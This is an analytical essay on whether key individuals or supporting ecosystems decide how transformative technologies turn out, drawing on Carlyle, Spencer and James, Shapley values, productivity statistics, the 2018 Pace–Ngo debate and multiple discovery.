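# Pivotal individuals or supporting ecosystems: what decides whether a transformative technology goes well

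## The two claims and how to measure one person's difference

A transformative technology is one that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, or that could end or permanently damage civilisation. Some people who study the history of such technologies, or hope to steer the next one, think a few people or ideas decide whether a powerful technology helps or harms. Others think those people are largely replaceable, and that the outcome depends mostly on earlier ideas, collaborators, money and institutions. The debate goes back to the nineteenth century and has come up again in AI safety, the research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, where Ben Pace and Richard Ngo debated it in 2018.

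The answer affects how people spend money and choose careers. Donors who believe that a few rare people are decisive will put most of their effort into finding them, while donors who think those people are replaceable will do better to pay for training, tools and steady salaries, and to worry less about exactly who turns up.

### Stating the claims so that they could be wrong

People usually state both positions so loosely that no fact could count against either. Tighter versions are possible.

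A keystone individual is a person whose removal would change the outcome far more than a typical participant's would. The keystone claim is that removing a few named people or ideas at a given date, with everything else left as it was, would have changed the lasting outcome.

An ecosystem here is the set of earlier ideas, collaborators, rivals, funders, tools and institutions that a contribution depends on. The ecosystem claim is that if the same person had been removed and the ecosystem left intact, other people would have filled the gap and the lasting outcome would have been much the same.

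The date at which we imagine removing a person affects what the result shows. Removing a physicist ten years before a discovery gives colleagues ten years to make it on their own, while removing the same physicist a week before leaves them nearly finished work to complete. The physicist may look dispensable in both cases, but only the first is evidence that somebody else would have had the idea. A tester also has to specify the outcome (for example, that a device exists by 1950, or that nobody ever uses it) and how long a gap may last before it counts as unfilled.

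The proviso about intact surroundings could let defenders of the ecosystem claim explain away counterexamples. If a field collapses after its founder dies, they can always reply that the ecosystem must have been weak. Defenders of the keystone claim can also protect it by picking the keystone after the event. Both sides ought to say beforehand who matters and which surroundings count as intact.

Both claims can also be false at once. In a fragile project with no spare people, losing any ordinary member might change the outcome. Nobody is a keystone, because everyone matters about equally, but nobody takes over a lost member's work either.

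More often, each claim is probably true of a different part of the same story. Suppose four laboratories are working towards a new type of nuclear reactor. Losing any one inventor would make almost no difference to whether the reactor appears, and would delay it by a year or two at most. But the four favour different designs, and one design yields bomb material as a by-product. Which laboratory finishes first matters a great deal, because factories, training and regulations will grow up around the first design that works. After that, a single minister may decide whether to export it. The ecosystem claim holds for who finds the idea and roughly when, while the keystone claim may well hold for which version the world gets and who decides about its use. Two people who disagree about whether "the reactor" depended on individuals can therefore both be right, because they may be talking about different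 parts of the story.

### Carlyle, Spencer, James and Hook

Thomas Carlyle (1840), in *Lectures on Heroes*, drew his great men from many trades, with Luther as priest, Shakespeare as poet and Napoleon as king, and held that universal history is "at bottom the history of the great men who have worked here". Herbert Spencer (1873), in *The Study of Sociology*, quoted that line in order to attack it. He argued first that, barring a miracle, a great man must be a product of what came before him: "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him." Spencer based this partly on the racial biology of his day, which deserves no weight, but his second argument doesn't depend on it. Even if great men did not owe their origins to their societies, he argued, they could do nothing without what other people had accumulated. Watt could not have made his steam engine in a tribe without iron, or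 in England before there were lathes, and Laplace would not have got far in celestial mechanics without a mathematics that goes back to the Egyptians. Spencer conceded that in early societies, whose histories are mostly wars, the capable leader was all-important, or nearly so. But he thought that as war recedes and societies grow more complex, new institutions and habits appear "without the thought of any king or legislator".

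William James used Darwin's reasoning to answer Spencer in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880). An animal's surroundings explain whether an odd trait survives, but not why the animal was born with it. In the same way, James argued, a society selects its geniuses without producing them, and adopting one changes the society much as a new species changes a region. He asked whether another mother in Stratford would have had to bear a duplicate Shakespeare if the first had died in infancy. But James did not return to Carlyle's view. He thought that a community stagnates without individuals, and that an individual's "impulse dies away without the sympathy of the community". The American philosopher Sidney Hook later divided great men into two kinds in *The Hero in History* (1943). According to a review in The Spectator (1945), Hook's eventful man has an influence that nobody else would have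 had in his absence, but it comes from what he does rather than who he is. The example is the emperor Constantine, who was no hero in character. The event-making man changes history through his own exceptional qualities. According to *The Philosophy of History and Necessity* (A.A.B., 1943), a Marxist reply to Hook, he also objected that a society's need for a great man does not guarantee that one will appear.

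Given Hook's distinction, anyone looking for the next eventful person should look for the position, since whoever holds it will matter, but an event-making person may start out with no position at all.

Spencer and James, though, were largely arguing about different things. Watt needed iron and lathes, but that does not mean England had a second Watt. A person can depend completely on an ecosystem and still have no substitute in it. Spencer's examples support the ecosystem claim only if somebody else was close to the same idea, and the need for iron and lathes is no evidence of that. The usual evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same finding. James saw the gap and illustrated it with an omelette, for which broken eggs are necessary but not sufficient.

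James was less careful with his own evidence. He borrowed another writer's comparison of Sardinia and Sicily, neighboring islands. Sicily had the more brilliant history, although Sardinia had the material advantages. The other writer thought Sardinia had stagnated because it never gained political autonomy. James attributed that failure to a lack of individuals with enough patriotism and ability being born there. But his only evidence that such people were absent was the stagnation he was using their absence to explain. The comparison is decent evidence that geography does not settle a society's fate, but it leaves open whether individuals, laws or the habits of a society's conquerors do. James's treatment of Sardinia is open to the complaint he made against Grant Allen, a follower of Spencer, whom he accused of deciding after the fact that each nation's character suited its habitat.

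James also argued more generally about which causes deserve attention. Everything in the universe, including the Milky Way, has some connection with the fall of a sparrow, but a person who wants to prevent the next fall should focus on the boy who threw the stone. James thought that Spencer, by pointing to the whole "aggregate of conditions", was blaming the Milky Way. Choosing causes that somebody can act on is a good rule, but it favours individuals less than James supposed. Universities and research funds are part of the surroundings too, and people can found or close them.

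The word "keystone" comes from ecology, where the American ecologist Robert Paine coined "keystone species" in 1969. He had kept a predatory starfish off a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State and watched mussels crowd out many of the other species there. James's example makes a similar point with a species that arrives rather than one that is removed. The analogy with a person is loose, because a keystone species fills a role that no other species does, but its individual members are easily replaced. Paine had to keep removing all the starfish, since another would have taken the place of any single one. Calling one person a keystone adds the claim that nobody else could fill that person's role.

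### Value with the person, value without

The standard measure of one person's difference is counterfactual impact, the value of what happened with the person minus the value of what would have happened without:

counterfactual impact = V(with) − V(without)

James used it informally when he asked what Germany would be like had Bismarck died in his cradle, or what would have become of England's imperial ideal if the young Robert Clive had succeeded in shooting himself at Madras. His confident answers were guesses. The difficulty is that nobody ever observes the second term.

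The word "without" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the person never lived, died just before making the contribution, or took a different job. The last meaning is the relevant one for someone choosing a career, and it also depends on what the runner-up would have done in the post and what the person would have done elsewhere. Suppose a chemist would produce 50 units of value in a post and the runner-up would produce 45. Having the chemist in the post adds 5 units. If the chemist gives up vaccine work worth 8 units to take it, the move makes the world worse off by 3 units, not counting what the runner-up does instead.

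Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have made the same contribution, and how soon. Simple arithmetic shows why it shouldn't be treated as a yes-or-no matter, as it often is. Suppose a method yields 10 units a year for a century, 1,000 in all, and its inventor had never existed.

| What happens after the removal | Loss |
|---|---|
| Someone else finds the same method two years later | 20 |
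| Someone else finds it two years later, in a version worth 9 a year | 118 |
| A 95% chance that someone finds the same method two years later, and a 5% chance that nobody ever does | 69 |

In all three rows, most observers would call the inventor replaceable. But with a slightly worse version, the world loses nearly six times as much as from the delay alone, because it loses one unit in each of the remaining 98 years in addition to the 20 units lost during the delay. A 5% chance of no successor more than triples the expected loss from the delay alone. So even if someone else would have done it, saying so may leave out most of what the person contributed.

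### Earlier, or different

Acceleration means bringing forward something that would have happened anyway. Trajectory change means changing which lasting outcome occurs. The first row of the table shows pure acceleration, where a benefit of 10 units a year arrives two years early and so adds 20 units.

Now suppose that a permanent outcome is worth 1,000,000 units, and that somebody raises its probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 50% to 50.1%. The expected gain is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 units. That is fifty times the value of the two-year acceleration, although the change in the odds is too small for anyone to notice. A shift of one in 50,000 would be worth as much as the acceleration.

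People who care about the very long run tend to prefer trajectory changes for this reason. The preference is reasonable if the inputs are, but there is reason to doubt them. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,000,000, which also magnifies mistakes. A well-meaning act that lowers the probability by 0.1% loses 1,000 units. Historians can sometimes estimate a two-year acceleration from how far along the rivals were, but they can't detect a 0.1% shift in the probability of an outcome, because history ran only once. So the evidence is weakest for the contributions that might matter most, which makes it easy to claim to have made one.

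James gives examples of both. He was certain that the American political reform movement of his day would win, but thought an adequate leader would accelerate it, so that it made more progress in one year than in ten without one. He also wrote that an observer could have predicted long in advance that Italy and Germany would unify if someone started the process, but not that in each country the smaller states would come under one dominant state instead of joining a federation. He attributed that to the accident that Bismarck, Cavour and Napoleon III held power at the same time. If he was right, these men changed the form of unification and perhaps its date, but it would probably have happened without them.

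A change in form counts as a trajectory change only if it lasts, however dramatic it looks at the time. James quoted the mathematician W. K. Clifford on the difference between a tree and a lump of gold. A young tree that is bent keeps the mark for good, while gold that has melted and cooled shows no sign of it. Some interventions in a technology last like the bend in the tree. An early technical standard, for example, can outlive every reason for its adoption because later work builds on it. Other interventions lose their effect within a few years, as competitors copy what works and drop what does not.

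The two categories overlap when the order of events matters. In ordinary times, developing a vaccine two years earlier gives people two extra years of its benefits. If the vaccine therefore exists before a pandemic rather than after it, those two years may determine whether a country's institutions survive.

### One thinker and two funders

Subtracting the outcome without a person from the outcome with them gives odd results when several causes are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, a project needs one thinker and one funder. Only one thinker can do it, but either of two funders, A and B, can cover the whole cost. All three take part, and the project succeeds, with a value of 1.

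Without the thinker, the project fails, which is a loss of 1. Without funder A, funder B pays, so the loss is 0, and the same is true in reverse. Measured one at a time, the thinker accounts for the whole project and the funders for none of it. But removing both funders together also produces a loss of 1, because the project needed money, even though it did not need either funder in particular. James's necessary and sufficient conditions do not quite cover this case, since funder A is not necessary, and is not sufficient without the thinker.

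In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit for such a result. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the value they add by joining. Each member's share is the average of that credit over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Member whose arrival completes the project |
|---|---|
| Thinker, A, B | A |
| Thinker, B, A | B |
| A, thinker, B | Thinker |
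| A, B, thinker | Thinker |
| B, thinker, A | Thinker |
| B, A, thinker | Thinker |

The thinker completes the project in four orders out of six, and each funder in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 1.

These shares depend on who else is around. If the two funders merge, the thinker's share falls to 1/2, although the thinker's work hasn't changed. If a third funder joins the original two, the thinker's share rises to 3/4. If instead a second thinker appears who could have done the same job, each of the four people gets 1/4, and the original thinker's counterfactual impact drops from 1 to 0. Much of the dispute between the keystone and ecosystem claims depends on whether that second thinker existed.

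Each calculation suits a different question. Removing one member measures what would be lost if that person alone were absent. Removing a whole group tests whether a function, such as funding, is essential. Comparing the two tests how robust the ecosystem is, meaning whether it still works after losing any one member. In the example, the funding is robust but the project is not. Shapley values divide credit or proceeds among people who have already succeeded together.

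Spencer's mocking analogy against hero-worship confuses how to divide credit with what would have happened without one contributor. He imagined someone who marvels at a grain of detonating powder because it fires a cannon and sinks a ship, but never mentions the main charge, the shell or the cannon. Giving the powder all the credit is absurd, and Shapley's method would give each of the four parts a quarter. But the powder's counterfactual impact is the whole sinking, because the ship would stay afloat if the powder were damp. The same is true of each of the other three parts, so the four counterfactual impacts add up to four sunk ships when there was only one. This is a problem only if someone adds them up, as charities do when they each claim the full counterfactual impact of a joint success and then publish the total.

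Shapley values also mislead when people use them to decide what to do next. Suppose funder B is deciding whether to pay. If A has firmly committed, B's money adds nothing to this project and should go elsewhere, even though B's Shapley value is 1/6. If B thinks there is a 90% chance that A will pay, B's money is worth a tenth of the project in expectation. If B thinks the chance is 50%, it is worth half. B needs to know its counterfactual impact, weighted by its uncertainty about A. It helps a great deal if the two funders talk, because if each is sure that the other will pay, a willing thinker can end up with no money.

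## The argument that a few people produce most of the progress

Supporters of the keystone claim often start from a striking statistic. A few founders own most of the wealth in start-ups and a few scientists collect a large share of the citations, so a few people must account for most of the progress. Getting from the statistic to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. Output is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for a large share of the total.
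2. Measured success, such as citations or earnings, tracks a person's effect on the outcome.
3. The differences come from the people themselves and not from luck.
4. The people at the top are hard to replace.

The statistics support only the premise about heavy tails. Anyone who wants to act on the argument by hiring or funding the right people also has to recognise them before they succeed.

### How much the top 1% produce

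Height is not heavy-tailed, because no man is as tall as 100 people, as Ngo put it in his account of the 2018 debate with Pace. Wealth is. The usual model for such a quantity is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a person's output exceeds x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest possible output, and a lower α means a heavier tail. As long as α is greater than 1, the top fraction p of people hold this share of the total:

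share of the top p = p^(1−1/α)

In a Pareto distribution, the people above any cutoff produce, on average, α/(α−1) times that cutoff. The cutoff is m for the whole population and m × p^(−1/α) for the top fraction p, so the top group's average output is p^(−1/α) times the general average. Multiplying by p, the group's share of the population, gives the formula for its share of total output, p^(1−1/α).

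| α | Top 20% | Top 1% | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 34% | 5% | 0.2% |

So a field can be called "heavy-tailed" whether the top 1% do half the work or a twentieth of it. The last column matters more for the keystone claim. In a field of 10,000 people, the most productive person accounts for roughly 5% of the total at α = 1.5, which is a lot for one person but far from most of the progress.

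The oldest data on scientists come from the American statistician Alfred Lotka, who counted papers in chemistry and physics in 1926. He found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and 11 with three. If that rule held exactly and no author wrote more than 100 papers, the most prolific 1% of authors would write about 19% of all papers.

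*How much does performance differ between people?* (Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, 2021) collects similar figures for many occupations. Some of the shares below come from curves fitted to the data rather than raw counts.

| Measure | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% |
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
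| World income in 2005 | 21% |
| Citations over a whole career, among long-serving scientists | 7.2% |
| Papers over a whole career, among the same scientists | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Output in jobs of low complexity, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

Statisticians class the papers as heavy-tailed and the cooks as thin-tailed, yet the top 1% have almost the same share in both. Daniel and Todd therefore advise against treating heavy tails as a yes-or-no property. The top 1%'s share also depends on who is counted. Lotka counted everyone who had published even once, many of whom soon left science, while the scientists in the table all had long careers. That difference probably explains most of the gap between 19% and 4%.

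Todd summarised the same research for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), writing that people often fail to appreciate these differences but also often oversell them. The citation data fit this view. Measured by citations, the best scientists are several times as productive as the typical one, but the larger ratios people usually have in mind when they talk about power laws are found only among start-ups or bestsellers.

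### Pace and Ngo in 2018

Pace and Ngo debated how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy and strategy. Ngo was optimistic and Pace pessimistic. The debate was a public "double crux", in which two people look for a point that would change both their minds. Pace and Ngo didn't find one at the event, but in later discussion they traced much of their disagreement to different pictures of where impact comes from. Ngo then wrote up both positions. Pace endorsed the wording of the main disagreements as broadly accurate, but said he had spent at most 20 or 30 hours thinking about policy as a career. Ngo warned readers that he had given his own side many more words.

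Pace argued that the impact small groups can have has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so people should put significant effort into learning to use high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed on a huge scale. He expected most projects to achieve nothing, and a few to solve an open problem or make it easier for people to coordinate. He thought talented people could often find the places where a big win was possible, though much less often in policy, and that AI policy was a poor place either to get big wins or to learn this way of thinking.

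Ngo disagreed with all three claims to some degree. He accepted that success had become far more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, but argued that impact often has a very different distribution because successful people and companies can be replaced. Without Facebook, MySpace would have been the leading social network. Yahoo could have taken Google's place, and Leibniz could have taken Newton's. The substitutes would probably have been only slightly worse. In his view, network effects and global markets now turn a small difference in quality into a huge difference in earnings. If everybody switches to a search engine that is 2% better than its rival, the winner takes all the revenue, but users are only 2% better off.

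He also thought the winners had less power than they seemed to. Facebook's executives depend on their users' trust and have to worry about antitrust cases, and Wikipedia's founders rely on editors who are committed to impartiality.

One reader replied that companies may be harder to replace than discoveries. An early and fairly arbitrary design choice can determine who uses a product, and a company with a billion users may be unable to change it. Meanwhile, network effects keep out rivals with a different design. The reader admitted having no convincing example, but the objection is fair because Ngo assumes that the replacement would have been much the same product.

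Ngo also argued that the previous fifty years had seen few extreme transformative events, and that information technology had done little for labour productivity. He withdrew the productivity claim after another reader pointed out that many economists credit information technology with much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s and early 2000s. The correction doesn't show that individual founders were pivotal, though, because a technology can matter enormously even if no particular company does.

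On high-variance strategies, Ngo answered that entrepreneurs already pursue scale by every risky method they can think of, so others have probably tried most routes to large influence. He also distinguished ambitious goals from risky methods, saying that a start-up with a crazy idea should usually carry it out in a boring way, by joining Y Combinator, raising venture capital and following the standard advice.

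Whether extra risk helps also depends on how likely success already is, as a reader of the exchange noted. Suppose a field needs a score of 100 to prevent a disaster, and ordinary methods would score about 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If scores are normally distributed, its chance of success is about 2%. Riskier methods with the same average and a standard deviation of 40 would raise the chance to 31%. But if the average is 120, the same switch lowers the chance from 98% to 69%, so Pace's advice suits people who expect ordinary methods to fail.

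Ngo's case for policy was that governments can have a very large effect because of their size and their power to coerce. He listed the eradication of smallpox and polio (though polio had not been eradicated), space technology and the internet as massive wins of the past half-century that governments drove. He also included the fall in poverty across Asia. To the extent that any small group deserved credit for it, he credited Asian governments and the policies of leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew.

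Ngo thought his own side had a good chance of influencing governments because it had able people, money for lobbying, ties to leading universities, and members whose friends would probably end up in senior posts. It lacked popular support, which he considered less important. It also didn't know what to ask for, which he saw as a reason to do more policy research. He took his view of timing from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real change comes in a crisis and then depends on the ideas "that are lying around". Ngo expected AI systems to cause political and economic shocks within a few decades, and governments would then panic and turn to whichever advisers were ready.

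This disagrees with Pace's first claim less than it seems to. A handful of advisers who shape a law at the right moment are a small group with a very large impact. Their impact comes from their position, like that of Hook's eventful man, but Pace never said it had to come from genius. The two men really disagreed about where small groups should look for leverage, because they had different fears about AI. Ngo thought somebody would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but that it would need careful oversight and had perhaps an even chance of getting it. Pace thought a solution was unlikely, but that if one were found, it would probably be put into practice well.

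### Skill or luck

In 2018, Ngo conceded that a small group of people seemed to have a large influence on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He tentatively compared them to famous investors who made billions from a single insight that suited its time, but who may have known no more than anyone else about other matters. He suggested that spotting a neglected problem early is weak evidence of being exceptional in general.

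Ngo has since changed his mind. In an online discussion from around the end of 2025, he wrote that he used not to believe in heavy-tailed impact on a gut level. He had assumed that Peter Thiel and Elon Musk kept getting lucky, and that the early rationalists, an internet community that took AI risk seriously long before most academics did, had been lucky too. He now thought that people could be "good not just lucky", which also changed his view of whom the field should recruit. He attributed his earlier belief to psychological blockers, and his new one partly to years of contact with people he considered world-class. His experience is not much evidence for anyone else. It also doesn't answer his own objection from 2018, because Leibniz developed calculus too, even though Newton was about as good as anyone has ever been.

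A run of successes is some evidence of skill. Suppose 10,000 founders each have a 1% chance of getting rich from any given company. By luck alone, about 100 would succeed with their first company, about one would succeed with both of their first two, and probably none would succeed with all of their first three. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. A founder who has already sold a company has money, contacts and a reputation, which make a second success easier even without any extra skill.

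Robert Merton, an American sociologist, described the same process in science in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will receive more. Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that lesser-known colleagues made independently. Their fame then brings them more resources and readers. This process can produce a heavy tail even among people of equal ability. A heavy tail can also arise when several personal qualities multiply, so that someone twice as good on each of five counts produces 32 times as much. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether skill or luck produced it.

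Separating the two would require running history several times. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this for pop songs in their 2006 Music Lab experiment. They recruited 14,341 people online to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used their choices as a measure of quality. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds", where download counts started at zero and participants could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

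When people could see the download counts, the popular songs became more popular and the unpopular ones less so, and the effect grew when the website listed the songs in order of downloads. The top song also differed between worlds. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. A large gap between the top performer and the rest may therefore be specific to one run of history. This lesson applies imperfectly to science, because a popular theory, unlike a popular song, still has to survive experiments. It applies better to which ideas and people attract attention.

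The most useful evidence about scientists comes from a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, which Daniel and Todd describe in detail. Sinatra's team started with more than 450,000 papers published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010. From these they selected 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. They generally counted the citations a paper had received ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between.

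They then modelled the citations to each paper as Q × p, where Q is a constant for each scientist and p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper. The data ruled out a simpler model in which all scientists had the same Q, so scientists do differ in a lasting way. But Daniel and Todd report that a scientist at the 99th percentile has a Q only 2.9 times the median, while a paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many citations as one with median luck. Given those two numbers, a single paper by the 99th-percentile scientist would get more citations than a single paper by a median scientist about 78% of the time. Over 30 papers each, the 99th-percentile scientist would almost always have the higher average.

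This is a problem for the keystone claim, which is usually about one decisive contribution. Luck influences a single paper more than it influences a whole career, where skill shows clearly.

Daniel and Todd conclude that total citations differ between scientists primarily because of Q. That does not quite follow from their figures, since the number of papers a scientist writes varies somewhat more than Q does and multiplies the total in the same way. Besides talent, Q includes anything else that stays the same through a career, which may include a famous supervisor or a fashionable field. But the random timing of the best papers is evidence against a strong snowball effect. If growing fame attracted more and more citations, the most-cited papers would cluster late in careers. Liu and colleagues (2018) later found hot streaks, in which a scientist's best papers come close together, but a streak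 could begin at any time. Neither finding covers people whose early bad luck drove them out of research, because the physicists in the main sample had all stayed.

A commenter in *Comments on Power Law Distribution of Individual Impact* similarly concluded that the data for many research fields do not support attributing the whole power law to how certain people think.

Evidence from before a career starts is better still, because later luck cannot have caused it. In mathematics, each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.5% more citations, according to research that Daniel and Todd cite. At that rate, ten extra points would be associated with about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. Talent may not explain the whole difference, because a high score may also help a pupil get into a better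 university. Overall, Daniel and Todd think predicted performance is heavy-tailed in science and probably in many other complex kinds of work, but they call the wider claim debatable and say their review left them a little less confident of it.

### What pay and citations measure

Even if skill explains most of the difference in measured success, that success may not reflect progress. Citations reflect what other researchers paid attention to, and a whole field can pay attention to the wrong thing. The AI researcher leogao wrote in *leogao's shortform* that research impact is extremely long-tailed and that most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction. If so, who has the most impact depends largely on who chooses good directions, and citations are a poor guide to that when the rest of the field is following the same fashion.

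Pay seems like a more rigorous test, because employers are spending their own money. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, after he turned down roughly half as much. Offers this large make such people seem nearly irreplaceable, but don't prove that they are.

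But the offers reflect what a researcher is worth to one firm competing with others. Suppose two firms are racing for a market worth $10 billion to the winner, and each has an even chance. A researcher who would raise either firm's chance to 53% is worth $300 million to the first firm if the rival would not otherwise hire them. If the rival would, the first firm is choosing between a 53% chance and a 47% chance, and the researcher is worth $600 million to it. The world gets the product in either case, perhaps a month sooner because of the hire, so most of the money pays for a change in who wins.

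Private value can also be far below public value. A safety method that every firm can copy for free earns its inventor very little, however much harm it prevents. So a person's salary sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on what the world would lose without them. The offers do show that several well-informed employers believed they could identify exceptional people in advance and did not expect to find equally good substitutes quickly. This modestly supports the premises about skill and replacement, although firms that outbid everyone else are also the most likely to have overestimated a candidate's value.

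Fame misleads in much the same way. *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* argues that people such as Newton, Darwin and Einstein reached revolutionary ideas largely on their own. Perhaps they did, but one person can develop an idea almost entirely alone while another, also working alone, is a few years behind. One reader guessed that without Einstein, someone else would have discovered relativity within 10 or 20 years.

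### Outliers that do harm

Pace's case for high-variance strategies depends on failures doing little harm. If most projects achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal, it makes sense to back many long shots. A reader of the 2018 exchange objected that small groups of passionate people have often changed the world for the worse, sometimes in ways they could have foreseen. Ngo agreed that some outcomes had been extremely harmful too, and named revolutions, campaigns against genetically engineered crops, climate scepticism and perhaps OpenAI. But he doubted that small groups had created many harmful technologies that would not have appeared anyway.

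Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea turned the objection into a general argument in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020). They contend that the usual reasons for expecting a few charitable projects to do enormous good are equally reasons for expecting a few to do enormous harm. So nobody should judge a type of project by its best examples. If 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 1,000 units of harm, 99% of the projects succeed but together they do 901 units of net harm.

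Kokotajlo and Oprea point out that a person who takes on an important task may keep out somebody more competent who would otherwise have noticed the need for it. If that happens, the loss is as large as the gain from success would have been. Suppose the task is worth 1,000 units, and a newcomer has a 5% chance of turning failure into success and a 2% chance of turning success into failure. The expected gain is 30 units, though the newcomer would probably claim 50.

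Another of their arguments is less convincing as it stands. They note that a project's effectiveness is the product of many factors, and that such products have heavy tails. This shows that effects vary enormously in size. But a product of positive numbers is never negative, so the argument implies a heavy tail of harm only if at least one factor, such as whether the project's basic aim is sound, can be negative.

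The standard example of a harmful outlier is Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors. In 1921 he discovered that a lead compound stops petrol engines from knocking, and towards the end of the decade he led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe coolant for refrigerators. Leaded petrol spread lead through much of the world, and lead damages children's brains. CFCs turned out to deplete the ozone layer, and governments later restricted them.

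Midgley's two global disasters, CFCs and leaded petrol, differ in how strongly they support the keystone claim. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had already made compounds of the CFC family in the 1890s, and manufacturers badly wanted a coolant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, so somebody else would probably have tried them within a few years. Leaded petrol was less inevitable. Midgley knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, and doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Midgley himself had to take time off to recover from lead poisoning. General Motors preferred an additive that it could patent and control. A different engineer, or a different decision by the company, might have led the industry to adopt another fuel.

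No one backing talented people at the time would have rejected Midgley. The American Chemical Society gave him the Priestley Medal, its highest award, in 1941.

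## The argument that someone else would have found it

Someone else would probably have tried Midgley's coolant within a few years. Defenders of the ecosystem claim think the same is true of most discoveries. They argue that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people find the same thing independently, so no particular finder is essential. An article in The Psychologist illustrates the argument with the light bulb. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented lamps in 1879, so a sociologist can say that the idea was "in the air" and that others would have invented the lamp if neither man had been born.

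That conclusion goes a step beyond the evidence. If both men made the lamp, neither was essential as long as the other was there, but this doesn't show that a third inventor would have made it without them. The argument also depends on double discoveries being typical, the two findings being the same, and the second finder coming along soon enough to matter.

### Counting multiples

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched histories of science for discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They listed 148, including calculus, oxygen, the telephone, and sunspots, which four astronomers reported in 1611. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples" and noted that many people had independently made the argument based on them, including Macaulay, Comte,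 Engels and Einstein.

Two years earlier, Merton had reported on 264 multiples that he and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined in detail. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the hypothesis he drew from them, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would mean that only the discoveries made once need a special explanation. His evidence included the English scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Later scientists made the same discoveries without having seen his work.

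Cavendish's case is good evidence about his own discoveries, but no single case can refute the hypothesis if every discovery made only once counts as a multiple that publication cut short. By 1963 Merton was more careful. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if only one or two people work on a problem, its solution may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

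He also allowed for genius. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. He counted at least 32 discoveries by Lord Kelvin that other scientists also made. Kelvin's colleagues could therefore have made each of these without him, though probably no single colleague could have taken his place.

### What chance alone would produce

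In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, some apples attract several hands and others none. The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed this into a general account of multiples. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution:

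P(n finders) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

Here λ is the average number of finders per possible discovery. The middle column shows the model's figures for λ = 1, next to the multiples that Merton and Barber counted.

| Independent finders | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | nobody can observe these |
| 1 | 368 | outside their count |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
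| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

Chance alone therefore produces a pattern close to the one that convinced people that discoveries are inevitable. But discoveries are not inevitable in this model, since people miss 37% of the possible ones, make 37% once and make 26% more than once.

For any given finder, the chance that nobody else would have found the same thing is e^(−λ), because each person contributes so little to the average that removing one leaves the expected number of others almost unchanged. At λ = 1 the chance is 37%, and at λ = 3 it is 5%. The 37% matches the table, where 368 of the 1,000 finders are alone. The share of discoveries with a single finder is higher, at 58% (368 of the 632 that somebody makes), because a discovery with three finders counts once among discoveries but three times among finders.

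The Poisson distribution fits Merton and Barber's data less well than it appears to. In a Poisson distribution, the number of cases with three finders divided by the number with two should equal λ/3, which gives a λ of about 0.85 for their data. Comparing four finders with three should give the same λ, but it gives 1.33. The data also include 11 cases with six or more finders, far more than the distribution predicts. This would be explained if most ideas attracted few searchers and a few attracted many, in which case the average is a poor guide to any particular idea.

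The model also leaves out unequal ability. Suppose one specialist has a 95% chance of solving a problem and nine colleagues have a 1% chance each. The expected number of solvers is 1.04, from which the formula gives a 65% chance that somebody else would succeed without the specialist, but the true chance is 9%. Two fields can have the same expected number of solvers even if one has many substitutes and the other has almost none.

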